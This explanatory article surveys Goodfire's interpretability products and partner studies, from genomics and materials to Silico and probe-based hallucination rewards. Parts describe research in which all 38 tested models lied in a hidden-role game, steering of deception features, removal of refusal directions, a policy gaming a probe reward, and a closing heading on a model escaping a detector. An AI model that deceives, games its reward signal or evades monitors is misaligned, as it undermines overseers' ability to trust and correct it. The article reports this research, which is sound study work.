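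Arc used methods other than Goodfire's features to control the designs it has tested in a laboratory. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of viruses that infect bacteria, then had it design new ones, and 16 of 285 designs worked. To design DNA with a chosen pattern of accessibility (how open it is to the cell's machinery), the researchers guided Evo 2's output with separate prediction models, and tests in mouse stem cells largely confirmed the patterns. The article also lists four kinds of outside research with Evo 2, including work on disease risk and farm animals. In Arc's descriptions, none of this research relies on Goodfire's features.

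The interpretability results passed peer review and were published in *Nature*. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) presents Evo 2's internal features as evidence that the model has learned real biology. Several Goodfire employees are co-authors.

Evo 2 is also the only one of these cases where outside groups have tested Goodfire's features on a task. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, the University of Utah and elsewhere, examined the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The feature activated cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated where there was no prophage.

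They scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Goodfire's prophage feature | 0.636 |
| Small classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| geNomad, the best conventional tool | about 0.79 |

A single feature from an autoencoder trained without labels came fairly close to the performance of geNomad, a classifier trained to detect prophages. This supports the claim that Evo 2 has learned what prophages look like. It is much weaker support for using the feature as a detector, since geNomad does better.

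*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that began at a hackathon, describes a search for antibiotic resistance genes. A linear probe on Evo 2's activations reached an AUROC of 0.888, and an attention probe reached 0.977. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Goodfire's autoencoder also yielded features related to resistance, but they were less consistent than the probes. The researchers treat these features only as candidates because they chose them and displayed their activations on the same data.

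### Prima Mente and Alzheimer's disease

Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for neuroscience, wanted to know how its model Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. The 7-billion-parameter model reads fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with chemical marks on the DNA called methylation. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis et al., 2025) reports high accuracy in detecting both Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Knowing which signals the model used would help the company choose which markers to test in its laboratory, since it can pursue only a few of the thousands of possibilities.

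Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes the search:

1. Goodfire trained probes on the model's last layer. They could read off a fragment's methylation and its length accurately, but did less well at where in the genome the fragment came from.
2. To learn which of these signals the model uses, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
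3. Goodfire then left the model behind. It took seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which made 2,478 candidate measurements, and kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, made a diagnosis from these 11 numbers.

The training data came from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's. Goodfire tested the simple model on 25 people from a different study and repeated the procedure with the kinds of measurement earlier researchers had proposed.

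| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The ranking favours fragment length, but the intervals are wide and overlap. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease and 13 did not, there would be 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the model ranked about 122 of them correctly. Each patient would appear in 13 pairs, so one patient's scores could move the AUROC by up to 8 points.

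Goodfire raises another concern besides the wide interval. Its method shows what drives the model's predictions, and fragment length could be a side effect of how people collected the data. The second study collected its samples separately, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. The final model scored 0.51 on a dataset of Parkinson's patients, no better than guessing, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

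In the research post, Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept, but its marketing makes stronger claims. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. It also says the result was validated on an independent cohort, without mentioning that the cohort had 25 people. The customer story, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, says experimental validation is still under way and a publication will follow.

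Prima Mente has also spoken publicly, and the trade publication GEN reported the finding about fragment patterns in an article on the company, along with its plans to follow patients over time. This confirms that Prima Mente takes the result seriously, but independent confirmation would need a larger group of patients and researchers outside the two companies.

### Mayo Clinic

Goodfire announced a collaboration with Mayo Clinic, the American hospital system, in September 2025, but described only goals, such as finding new disease markers in genomics models. According to the announcement, Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology, so its participation isn't an independent endorsement.

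The first detailed result came in April 2026. Doctors who sequence a patient's genome often find a variant whose effect nobody knows, and the public database ClinVar lists about 2 million of these. In Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, Evo 2 processes the DNA sequence with and without the variant, and a probe uses the difference in activations to predict whether the variant causes disease.

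Goodfire's probe combines activations from many positions in the sequence using covariance, which measures how features vary together. The usual approach is to average the activations, but this loses information about which features occur together. Suppose a sequence has two positions and two features. If both features fire at the first position and neither fires at the second, the activations are (1, 1) and (0, 0). If each feature fires at a different position, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, but the covariance differs, so the probe can tell them apart.

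Goodfire reports an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants that change a single letter, and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which the probe had not seen in training. *EVEE* (Pearce et al., 2026), the preprint about the same work, reports the same scores but gives 833,000 variants. Experts had already classified the variants in these tests. The probe may do worse on the 2 million uncertain ones, which are likely to be harder and are the ones doctors need help with.

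To produce the explanations, Goodfire trained further probes to recognise known biological elements, such as the sites where a cell cuts and joins genetic messages. If a probe's confidence in such a site falls from 90% in the normal sequence to 20% in the variant, the variant has probably disrupted it. A language model writes a one-paragraph explanation from these changes and facts about the gene. On 154 well-studied variants, an LLM judge scored the explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for explanations written without the probes' results. Goodfire says experts should treat the explanations as hypotheses.

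The predictions are free to browse online, and the *EVEE* dataset has a row for each of 4,252,870 variants. At publication, the preprint was still in peer review. The system uses no sparse autoencoder, but Goodfire mentions autoencoders as a possible addition because probes for known elements can't detect a mechanism that nobody has named yet.

### Radical AI

Among Goodfire's scientific partners, Radical AI, which uses AI and robotic laboratories to develop new materials, came closest to using a model's internals to control it. When Goodfire announced the partnership in July 2025, it talked about understanding what materials models learn about the link between structure and properties. The published result, Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* (2026), instead gets a model to generate better candidates.

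MatterGen is a diffusion model that generates crystal structures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The goal was to find semiconductors with a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to conduct) of 4 to 6 electronvolts. After the usual fine-tuning, only 15% of MatterGen's candidates had a band gap in this range. Only 6.5% were also stable, novel and different from the others in the batch, which a candidate must be to be worth pursuing.

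Goodfire added a probe that reads MatterGen's activations partway through generation and predicts the band gap of the final material. The software accepts any step that moves this prediction closer to the target. It may also accept a step that moves the prediction further away, but larger moves away are less likely to be accepted. Occasionally accepting a worse step helps the search avoid settling too early on one kind of material.

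Goodfire reports about 30% more viable candidates in the target range, and 27% elsewhere in the same post. With a 6.5% baseline, a 30% increase means about 84 useful candidates per thousand instead of 65. The method also did better than fine-tuning alone at every guidance strength Goodfire tried. Guidance strength is how strongly the requested band gap influences the model, and increasing it normally hits the target more often but makes the candidates less varied.

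Radical AI staff co-wrote the post. The figures are based on calculated properties, and the post reports no synthesis of the new materials. In Latent Space's *The Self-Driving Lab*, a podcast episode from June 2026, Radical AI's Joseph Krause argued that a materials company's lasting advantage comes from its laboratory rather than its model. A better generator saves a laboratory some failed attempts, but the value of 30% more candidates depends on what happens when the laboratory makes and tests them.

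This use falls between reading and steering, because the software uses the probe to decide which steps to discard and retry but never edits an activation. Goodfire has applied a similar idea to language models by using probes as a training signal to reduce hallucinations.

### How many of these uses steer a model?

| Partner | Model | Reading or editing | Who measured the result | How far it got |
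|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Llama 3.1 8B | Reading | Goodfire and Rakuten | In production |
| Apollo Research | Llama 3.3 70B | Reading | Apollo Research | Peer-reviewed paper; no stated link to Ember |
| Haize Labs | Language model | Editing, to find weaknesses | No figures from Goodfire | Research |
| Arc Institute | Evo 2 | Reading, with early attempts at steering | Goodfire and Arc; two outside groups tested features | Peer-reviewed paper |
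| Prima Mente | Pleiades | Reading | Goodfire, with Prima Mente's data | Laboratory validation under way |
| Mayo Clinic | Evo 2 | Reading | Goodfire, in collaboration with Mayo | Preprint and public website |
| Radical AI | MatterGen | Reading, to accept or reject steps | Goodfire and Radical AI | Computed results |

Six of the seven mainly read a model's internals, one edited a model for testing, and none steered a language model that the public used. The only use known to have reached production is a detector.

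Four of the seven projects involve scientific models, which tilts the count further toward reading than it would be for chatbots alone. Of the three that involve language models, two involved reading the model's internals and one involved editing them. Goodfire also chose which projects to publicise, and a company that used Ember to make its chatbot more concise would have had little reason to announce it. Mehta's figure of hundreds of researchers using the service suggests that many uses were never written up. Still, a successful steered product would have been a strong advertisement for Ember, and Goodfire had more than a year to present one.

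In its post on Evo 2, Goodfire wrote that users can prompt a language model to get the behaviour they want, but a model that only handles DNA can't take instructions. Goodfire has also argued that people can't tell what a DNA sequence means at a glance, which makes such models hard to control through their inputs. Steering would therefore be most valuable in scientific models, where Goodfire found it hardest. It works better in language models, but users can prompt those instead.

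The alternatives to reading a model's internal features are weaker. Rakuten would otherwise have had to pay for a large model to check every message, or fine-tune a separate model. Prima Mente could not simply ask its Pleiades model why it had made a diagnosis. In an interview with Latent Space, Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discussed using the same tools in genomics, medical imaging and materials to catch models that rely on spurious correlations and to extract new knowledge from models.

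These projects also required custom work from Goodfire. Ember's public service covered only two Llama models, so none of the four scientific partners could have used it on their own model. Goodfire trained a new dictionary even for Rakuten, and at Prima Mente its researchers joined the customer's team and built the analysis there. Goodfire's customer stories list the service for both Rakuten and Prima Mente as "Ember Platform", but these customers bought something closer to a research collaboration than to the self-service product Goodfire launched in 2024.

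## What happened to outside research when the Ember API closed?

Outside researchers can still run most of the experiments they did with Ember, because Goodfire published the dictionaries behind it a year before closing the service. But they lost Ember's feature labels, search functions and scale for measuring the strength of an edit. Three studies of Llama 3.3 70B relied on Ember in different ways and show how much these losses matter.

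### Turning down deception features

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt of the software company AE Studio used Ember to study why language models sometimes claim to be conscious. They told seven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on their own focus, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six described an experience in at least 96% of trials. After control prompts, such as one about Roman history, the rate was at or near zero for every model except Claude 4 Opus.

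To test whether such claims were role-play, the team needed a model it could edit, so it used Llama 3.3 70B. It picked features with labels about deception and role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". In each trial it adjusted two to four of them at once, then asked Llama whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment. Llama answered yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down (−0.6 to −0.4 on Ember's scale) and in 16% of 50 trials with them turned up (0.4 to 0.6).

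Turning up the role-play features did not produce more claims of experience, as it should have if the claims were an act. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it *denies* being conscious. The edits produced no claims of experience after the control prompts, so they don't simply make Llama answer yes more often. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, Llama scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. The team takes this as a sign that the features track honesty in general.

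That gap is hard to interpret because it compares suppression with amplification. Suppression may have helped, amplification may have done damage, or both may be true. In Goodfire's own test, a pirate feature unrelated to deception was already producing a factual error at 0.6.

### Searching for deception by label

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025), from a month earlier, is hard to reconcile with the honesty interpretation. It tested 38 models in a game adapted from Secret Hitler, in which the model secretly leads the villains and another player demands to know which side it is on. An honest answer probably loses the game, and all 38 models lied at least once.

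The team then opened Goodfire's dashboard for Llama 3.3 70B, searched the labels for deception and tuned more than 100 features. One of them had the same label as a feature in the consciousness study, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Llama kept claiming to be a Snail when it was leading the Slugs, whether the feature was set to −1 or +1. Tuning a feature for bananas did suppress talk of bananas, so the dashboard was working.

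If the tactical deception feature tracked honesty in general, turning it down should have made Llama more truthful about its side. The simplest explanation for why it didn't is that the label doesn't accurately describe what the feature does. The two results could still be compatible, because an edit of −1 is stronger than any that Berg and colleagues used, and a game gives the model a reason to lie that a direct question about consciousness doesn't. DeLeeuw and colleagues also call their steering results preliminary.

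The team also couldn't know whether the features Goodfire had filtered out of the dictionary included any about deception. A failed search for a working feature has at least three possible explanations: the model has no such feature, the autoencoder didn't learn it, or Goodfire removed it.

A second experiment did not use labels. The team wrote 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information, then compared the average activation of every feature between replies that made the trade and replies that refused. The two groups separated fairly clearly with both of Goodfire's dictionaries. The top features in the 8B dictionary had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions". These labels describe trading, so the separation may reflect how much a text is about trades and have little to do with ethical judgement.

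Hosting made this kind of work possible for people without much hardware. DeLeeuw and colleagues, who were independent researchers, shortened one version of their game to run on a T4, a modest GPU, alongside a small Gemma model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 GB of memory, roughly nine times what a T4 has. Ember was also cheap. If each TruthfulQA answer used 300 tokens, asking all 817 questions under both of Berg and colleagues' settings would have cost less than a dollar at August 2025 prices.

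### Steering a model off topic

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of the three studies, and it passed peer review at ICML. Most of the team also works at AE Studio. Goodfire's post on the 70B dictionary lists one team member, Murat Cubuktepe, as an author, so the study is not entirely independent of Goodfire.

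They asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain ordinary things while they strengthened an unrelated feature. The answers usually wandered off topic. But in 3.8% of 4,877 replies, the model interrupted itself with something like "wait, that's not right", started again and did better, even though the feature was still strengthened. Four smaller Llama and Gemma models did this less than 1% of the time. In one example, Llama was asked to explain probability while a feature for body positions was strengthened. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a reasonable explanation that still mentioned Snell's law from optics.

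The model seems to detect the problem from its own text. When the researchers pasted the beginning of an off-topic reply into an unsteered Llama, it restarted the reply 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model.

McKenzie and colleagues used Ember's contrastive search to look for features involved in these restarts. The search compared Llama's normal answers to questions with the same answers shuffled so that none matched its question, and it returned 26 features. Switching off all 26 reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8% of replies. Switching off 26 random features with similar activity instead gave a rate of 4.2%, a rise within the margin of error.

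### What Goodfire released in January 2025

Goodfire published its dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10 January 2025, 18 days after launching Ember. They are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Goodfire said that the dictionaries powered Ember and that it wanted to speed up interpretability research.

Goodfire's model cards list the larger dictionary under the Llama 3.3 Community License and the smaller one under the Llama 3.1 version. These are Meta's licences for the Llama models themselves. They allow free use and modification, but with conditions, such as an acceptable-use policy, that ordinary open-source licences don't have.

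The download left out much of what made Ember convenient:

| Component | Ember | January 2025 release |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder weights | On Goodfire's servers | Included |
| Feature labels | Searchable | Not included; the model cards refer readers to Ember |
| Contrastive search and AutoSteer | Available | Not included |
| Strength of an edit | Typically −1 to 1, unit undefined | User's choice, in the dictionary's own units |
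| Features Goodfire judged harmful | Removed | Removed; safety researchers could ask for them |
| Computing | Goodfire's GPUs | User's GPUs |

Users of the downloaded weights could also do things that Ember didn't allow, such as inspecting a feature's direction, measuring its length and adding it at any layer. McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 because the restarts were easier to interpret there, although Goodfire had trained the dictionary on layer 50. They acknowledge that choosing a layer for its favourable results could introduce bias.

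Neuronpedia filled part of the gap in late 2025 by adding the 70B dictionary, with pages for its features, a search that runs the user's text through the model and, from 22 November, steering. A request can hold up to four prompts of 256 tokens each. Neuronpedia was still hosting the dictionary in July 2026, but with its own labels, so someone who knows a feature only by Goodfire's label may not find it there. For example, a small Google model labeled feature 45033 "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres".

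### The closure

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its post on the 70B dictionary that its "SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated". It put the same notice on its post about the 2024 preview. It gave no reason in either post and does not seem to have published one elsewhere.

The notice doesn't mention what would happen to the labels. In August 2026 the model card for the 8B dictionary still directed readers to Ember for them. Goodfire had also planned to describe its improved steering method in a research post in early 2025, but its blog listed no such post by that September.

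### Repeating the off-topic study without Ember

The study by McKenzie and colleagues is a good test of what survives, because the team published its code and described each step:

1. **Load the model and dictionary.** Both are still available to download, and the 38 prompts are in the paper's appendix.
2. **Choose the features to steer.** For each prompt, the team excluded the 100 features most active in a normal reply, which anyone can repeat. It also excluded features whose labels a language model rated as less concrete than the median, because a model is less likely to notice that it is drifting towards an abstract theme. This filter needs Goodfire's labels.
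3. **Apply the edit.** The team steered the model on its own machines and published the formula, so nothing is lost.
4. **Set the strength.** For each feature, the team searched for the strength at which the model's first attempt scored an average of 30 out of 100. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, sees the feature's label when it scores a reply. With a different label, it could score the same reply differently and lead to a different strength.
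5. **Find the 26 features.** The paper tabulates them, so a researcher should be able to switch off the same ones. But nobody outside Goodfire can run the original search again. About half of the 26 had effects that were near zero or in the opposite direction from the rest, and without the search function it is hard to find out why it chose them.
6. **Grade the replies.** Claude 4.5 Haiku is a hosted model too, and Anthropic could retire it. The team regraded 1,000 replies with four other judges, and all five ranked Llama 3.3 70B highest for successful restarts, so this dependency matters less.

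The main finding, that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes recovers from steering, should therefore be testable without Ember. The model also recovered in 3.6% of replies when the team steered it with directions made from Wikipedia articles, which required no dictionary. The evidence about the 26 features depends more on Ember. A researcher could replace the search with a simple ranking of features by the difference in their average activation between matched and shuffled answers, but it might return a different list. Neuronpedia's labels could replace Goodfire's in steps 2 and 4, though a label such as "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" would give a judge little idea of what to look for. The team's public code may include saved copies of Goodfire's labels, which would solve that problem.

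The consciousness experiment is harder to repeat. Berg and colleagues' plots identify the features by label and give their strengths in Ember's units. If Ember kept the preview's scale, a strength of −0.6 on a feature whose highest activation is 5 subtracts 3 times the feature's direction. But that scale is a guess, and Goodfire's model cards don't list the highest activations. A researcher could try different strengths until the original pattern appeared, but that would be tuning the experiment to get the expected answer.

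DeLeeuw and colleagues did their steering in the dashboard, so anyone repeating it would have to identify more than 100 features again without the search used to find them.

### Studies built on public tools

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) instead uses a model and dictionaries that anyone can download. It repeats some of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using Neuronpedia and the 32 Llama Scope dictionaries, one for each layer. Anyone with a suitable GPU can repeat the Llama experiments, even if Neuronpedia shuts down, whereas outsiders could never repeat the originals on Claude.

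Goodfire's dictionaries have some of the same durability because the company released them. Four months after the closure, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used the 8B dictionary to study flattery. Its method keeps only features whose activation changes steadily across seven graded levels, so it doesn't rely on feature labels. The study used layer 19 on the grounds that no other layer of the model has a public dictionary. Llama Scope does cover every layer, but its creators trained it on the version of Llama without instruction training.

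Public weights still leave room for mistakes. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the directions in Llama Scope vary in length, from 0.87 to 2.14 among the 40 features it examined, while every direction in Gemma Scope has length 1. If a paper reports only that it added 10 times a feature's direction, the size of the edit could be 8.7 or 21.4, depending on the feature. The study calls this a "silent reproducibility hazard". A reader with the dictionary file can measure the direction's length and calculate the size of the edit. For edits made through Ember, this was impossible before the weights came out, and it still requires knowing Ember's unit.

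Labels on a public platform can also change. Neuronpedia rewrote many of its Gemma Scope labels in its late 2025 update, so the same search can now return different features. But anyone can download the labels, so a researcher who keeps a copy can show which ones a study used.

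## What is Silico, and how do companies change models during training?

Goodfire launched Silico on 30 April 2026, within three months of closing Ember. Ember let customers adjust two Llama models that Goodfire hosted, whereas Silico is for people who train or fine-tune their own models. It gives them an AI agent that runs interpretability experiments on the model and helps them act on what it finds, often by changing how the model is trained.

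### The agent, the workspace and the GPUs

Goodfire's May 2026 product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, lists three parts of Silico. The agent, which Goodfire calls a "model neuroscientist", plans experiments, runs them and returns the results. The workspace is where a team trains and debugs its models. The third part is Goodfire's infrastructure for very large models, which runs both the agent and the workspace.

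Silico began as an internal tool. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's co-founder and chief technology officer, explained why in *Thinking in Silico*, an August 2026 episode of Nathan Labenz's AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. An interpretability researcher guesses what some neurons do, tests the guess, gathers evidence and then tries to refute the conclusion. He said agents are good at this work, and a large model is too complex for any person to keep in their head. Several agents can split up the problem and give the user the tested results.

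The agent runs on language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with instructions and tools that Goodfire's researchers wrote by hand. A customer could also give the job to a general coding agent such as Claude Code. Balsam says Silico adds better research judgement, working systems for training and studying models with more than a trillion parameters, and the ability to stay on one task for days. He bases the claim about judgement on customer feedback and hopes to find a way to measure it. Users can open any result and check the code behind it.

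Labenz described on the show a project that started from a failed training run. The customer had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training strengthens whatever scores well, and the model ended up starting every reply with the same token. More training may not fix this, because a model that never produces other openings can't be rewarded for them, and repeating the run is expensive. The user used Silico to isolate the cause of the repeated token and edit the weights to remove it, and got varied replies again without redoing the run. Labenz gave no figures for how varied the replies were or whether the edit damaged anything else. Figures on damage matter as much as figures on variety, because steering often has side effects.

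Cameron Berg, who had used Ember to study models' claims of consciousness, used Silico to add concepts to a model's activations and ask the model about them. The model couldn't tell whether anyone had added a concept, but it answered accurately when asked which concept it was.

Balsam also described a one-day hackathon at Goodfire that produced record-setting classifiers for biological risk in protein models, though he called such records niche. These results are the company's own reports. Balsam warned that agents can do brilliant work and still miss a detail that invalidates the result, so the user has to be good at catching errors.

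A tool that helps people edit models can also help them remove safeguards. Goodfire uses its own LLM judge and activation monitors to screen what users do. Balsam would let a user remove the refusal direction from a model with 8 billion parameters, but not remove the safeguards from one with several trillion.

On its home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, Goodfire promises to take AI training "from alchemy to precision engineering". Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher, has criticised the tool for adding "precision to the alchemy". The repaired training run fits his description. Finding and removing the fault was more precise than starting again with different settings, but it happened after the run had gone wrong and doesn't show whether the next run will collapse. Balsam concedes part of the point. He compares a model to an old codebase and says researchers have got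 much further in reading the code than in rewriting it.

### What Silico costs

At first, customers had to ask for access. The May product page showed no price, and Goodfire's *Request early access to Silico* form was still online in June. By August, Goodfire was selling subscriptions. Labenz's introduction to his Cognitive Revolution interview with Balsam lists a price of $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers, but in the interview they discuss $1,000 a month as the price for individuals too. According to the research firm Verdantix, individual researchers download Silico as a macOS program, and companies can install an enterprise version on their own infrastructure.

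The subscription buys credits, which pay for the agent's work or for rented GPUs. Balsam estimated that the credits would cover five to ten autonomous experiments a week, and hoped to double that within a month or two. Customers who connect their own GPUs pay Goodfire nothing for computing. In August, Goodfire also offered the first two months at half price and planned grants for researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. Balsam said Goodfire was not making significant money at this price.

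Goodfire still sells projects in which its own researchers work with the customer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview from March 2026, Balsam said these deals start in the seven figures. One Silico seat costs $12,000 a year. Customers of these projects mostly pay for the researchers, and Balsam expects to keep selling both the projects and Silico because skilled people get more out of the agents.

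It isn't clear whether Goodfire still sells Silico this way. Its site menu no longer lists Silico or any pricing. Goodfire may have only redesigned the menu, or it may have gone back to selling by request. The August terms are the latest public ones, so $1,000 is best read as a launch price that a buyer would need to confirm.

### Why Goodfire moved from steering to training

Balsam now calls using steering as a solution "cheating." One of his examples comes from WeirdChat, Transluce's collection of strange replies that models give reliably. When asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home if everyone else has had eight, models consistently say yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the answer to a neuron whose activation rises with the number of drinks, but too weakly. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer, and Balsam reports no side effects.

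In Balsam's view, this edit proves what caused the mistake but doesn't really fix the model, which still has a badly calibrated neuron. He wants to change what the model learns so that the neuron fires strongly enough without an edit.

Goodfire calls this approach *intentional design*, which McGrath set out in February 2026 in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the training objective, and train again, with no way to correct problems during the run. McGrath wants to see what each training example is about to teach the model and choose which parts it learns.

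His example is a text in which a model solves a maths problem while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, and it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the gradient, the quantity that training calculates to find out how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Each feature gets a score:

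$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, $f_{i,t}$ is the activation of feature *i* on token *t*, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at that point in the residual stream. A negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training tends to strengthen it. Suppose that, on one token, a maths feature has an activation of 2 and $d_i \cdot g_t$ is −0.3, while a pirate feature has an activation of 3 and a product of −0.2. Each contributes −0.6, so the token pushes the model equally towards maths and pirate speech. Goodfire's real example also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which nobody had intended to teach.

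The feature labels then let someone give feedback in plain English, such as "stop talking like a pirate", and match it to the features responsible. McGrath imagines a language model doing this for every training example, using written principles to decide what the trained model should learn.

McGrath says that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning pirate speech, because the data still rewards it and the model finds another way to represent it. He calls the resulting principle "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradients. Goodfire says it has algorithms that can select lessons without being bypassed, but the essay doesn't explain how they work. McGrath also admits that ordinary methods can solve this toy problem, such as rewriting the maths solutions without the pirate speech. His approach would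 add control over every example without new data.

A simpler version, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging, doesn't change the gradient. Researchers run a fine-tuning dataset through the model, look for active concepts they didn't mean to affect, and trace them to particular examples. Balsam says removing those examples and adjusting the training reward had about the same effect and caused about the same unintended damage. He says Goodfire has repeated this work on open models as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

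### How Goodfire trained a model to hallucinate less

The most detailed published example of Goodfire's approach uses probes instead of dictionary features. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking a long answer for hallucinations normally requires a large language model with web search, which is too slow and expensive to use on every reply during training. The Goodfire team instead used information in the model's own activations about whether its claims are true.

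The model was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, and the method had five stages:

1. **Label the claims.** Gemma answered long factual questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the checkable claims and used web search to mark each one as supported or hallucinated.
2. **Train probes to find hallucinations.** One probe reads Gemma's activations to find where each claim begins and ends. A second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
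3. **Ask for a revision.** When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to choose in a separate prompt whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a response that does so.
4. **Train probes to grade the revisions.** Gemini graded examples of these revisions, and the team trained two more probes to predict its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. **Use the grades as rewards.** During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each revision that the trained model writes. The probes score the frozen copy's activations, and that score becomes part of the reward.

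The reward is the probe's score multiplied by a grade for legibility and a grade for staying on topic. Without these grades, the model might learn to write anything that scored well on the probe, including nonsense. The frozen Gemma gives both grades, acting as an ordinary LLM judge. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team added a constraint that pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

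The probes remained in use after training. When they flagged a claim, the trained model wrote 32 possible revisions. A majority vote determined whether to correct or retract the claim, and the software inserted the highest-scoring revision of that kind into the answer. The model then continued from the revised text.

With all of this running, Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma produced by itself. They divide the reduction into three parts:

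| Where the reduction comes from | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Revisions in the answer make the model more accurate in the text that follows | 35 |
| The revisions themselves resolve false claims | 13 |

So a company that ran only the trained model, without the probes, would reduce hallucinations by 10% instead of 58%. The trained model hallucinated 31% less when its revisions were kept out of the answer, and the original Gemma did about as well with the probes and revisions but no reinforcement learning. Roughly half of the 58% reduction therefore needs no new training.

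The largest part is also the one the team understands least. McGrath suggested to The Cognitive Revolution that a revision stops one error from leading to others and gives the model an example, within the conversation, of checking its own work. Prasad and colleagues hypothesize that the revisions change what the model infers about its situation.

The monitoring caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and handled the remaining 42% badly. For every 1,000 hallucinations, that means about 325 corrected or retracted, 235 caught but not resolved, and 440 missed.

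Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to give the rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818, which is the basis for Goodfire's claim of one ninetieth the cost per intervention. The $3,818 doesn't seem to include paying Gemini to label the data that trained the probes. A company would pay for the labels once, so the saving grows with the amount of training.

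Gemma itself could serve as a much cheaper judge. The team had the original Gemma write 256 revisions for each hallucination, then chose the best using either the probes or Gemma's own written grades from 1 to 10. The probes did better by nearly 15 percentage points. Rakuten's detector had a similar advantage over prompting the same model.

**Side effects.** The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so making fewer claims doesn't explain why it hallucinated less. With revisions in the text, the number fell to 59.1. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores barely moved, and the largest fall was on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%. In rare cases, repeated revisions made an answer incoherent.

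All the main results depend on Gemini, which labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes would learn the mistake and the evaluation would score it as correct. The team audited the grades by hand to reduce this risk, but it designed the audit itself. The published test also covers just one fairly small model.

### Can a model learn to escape the detector?

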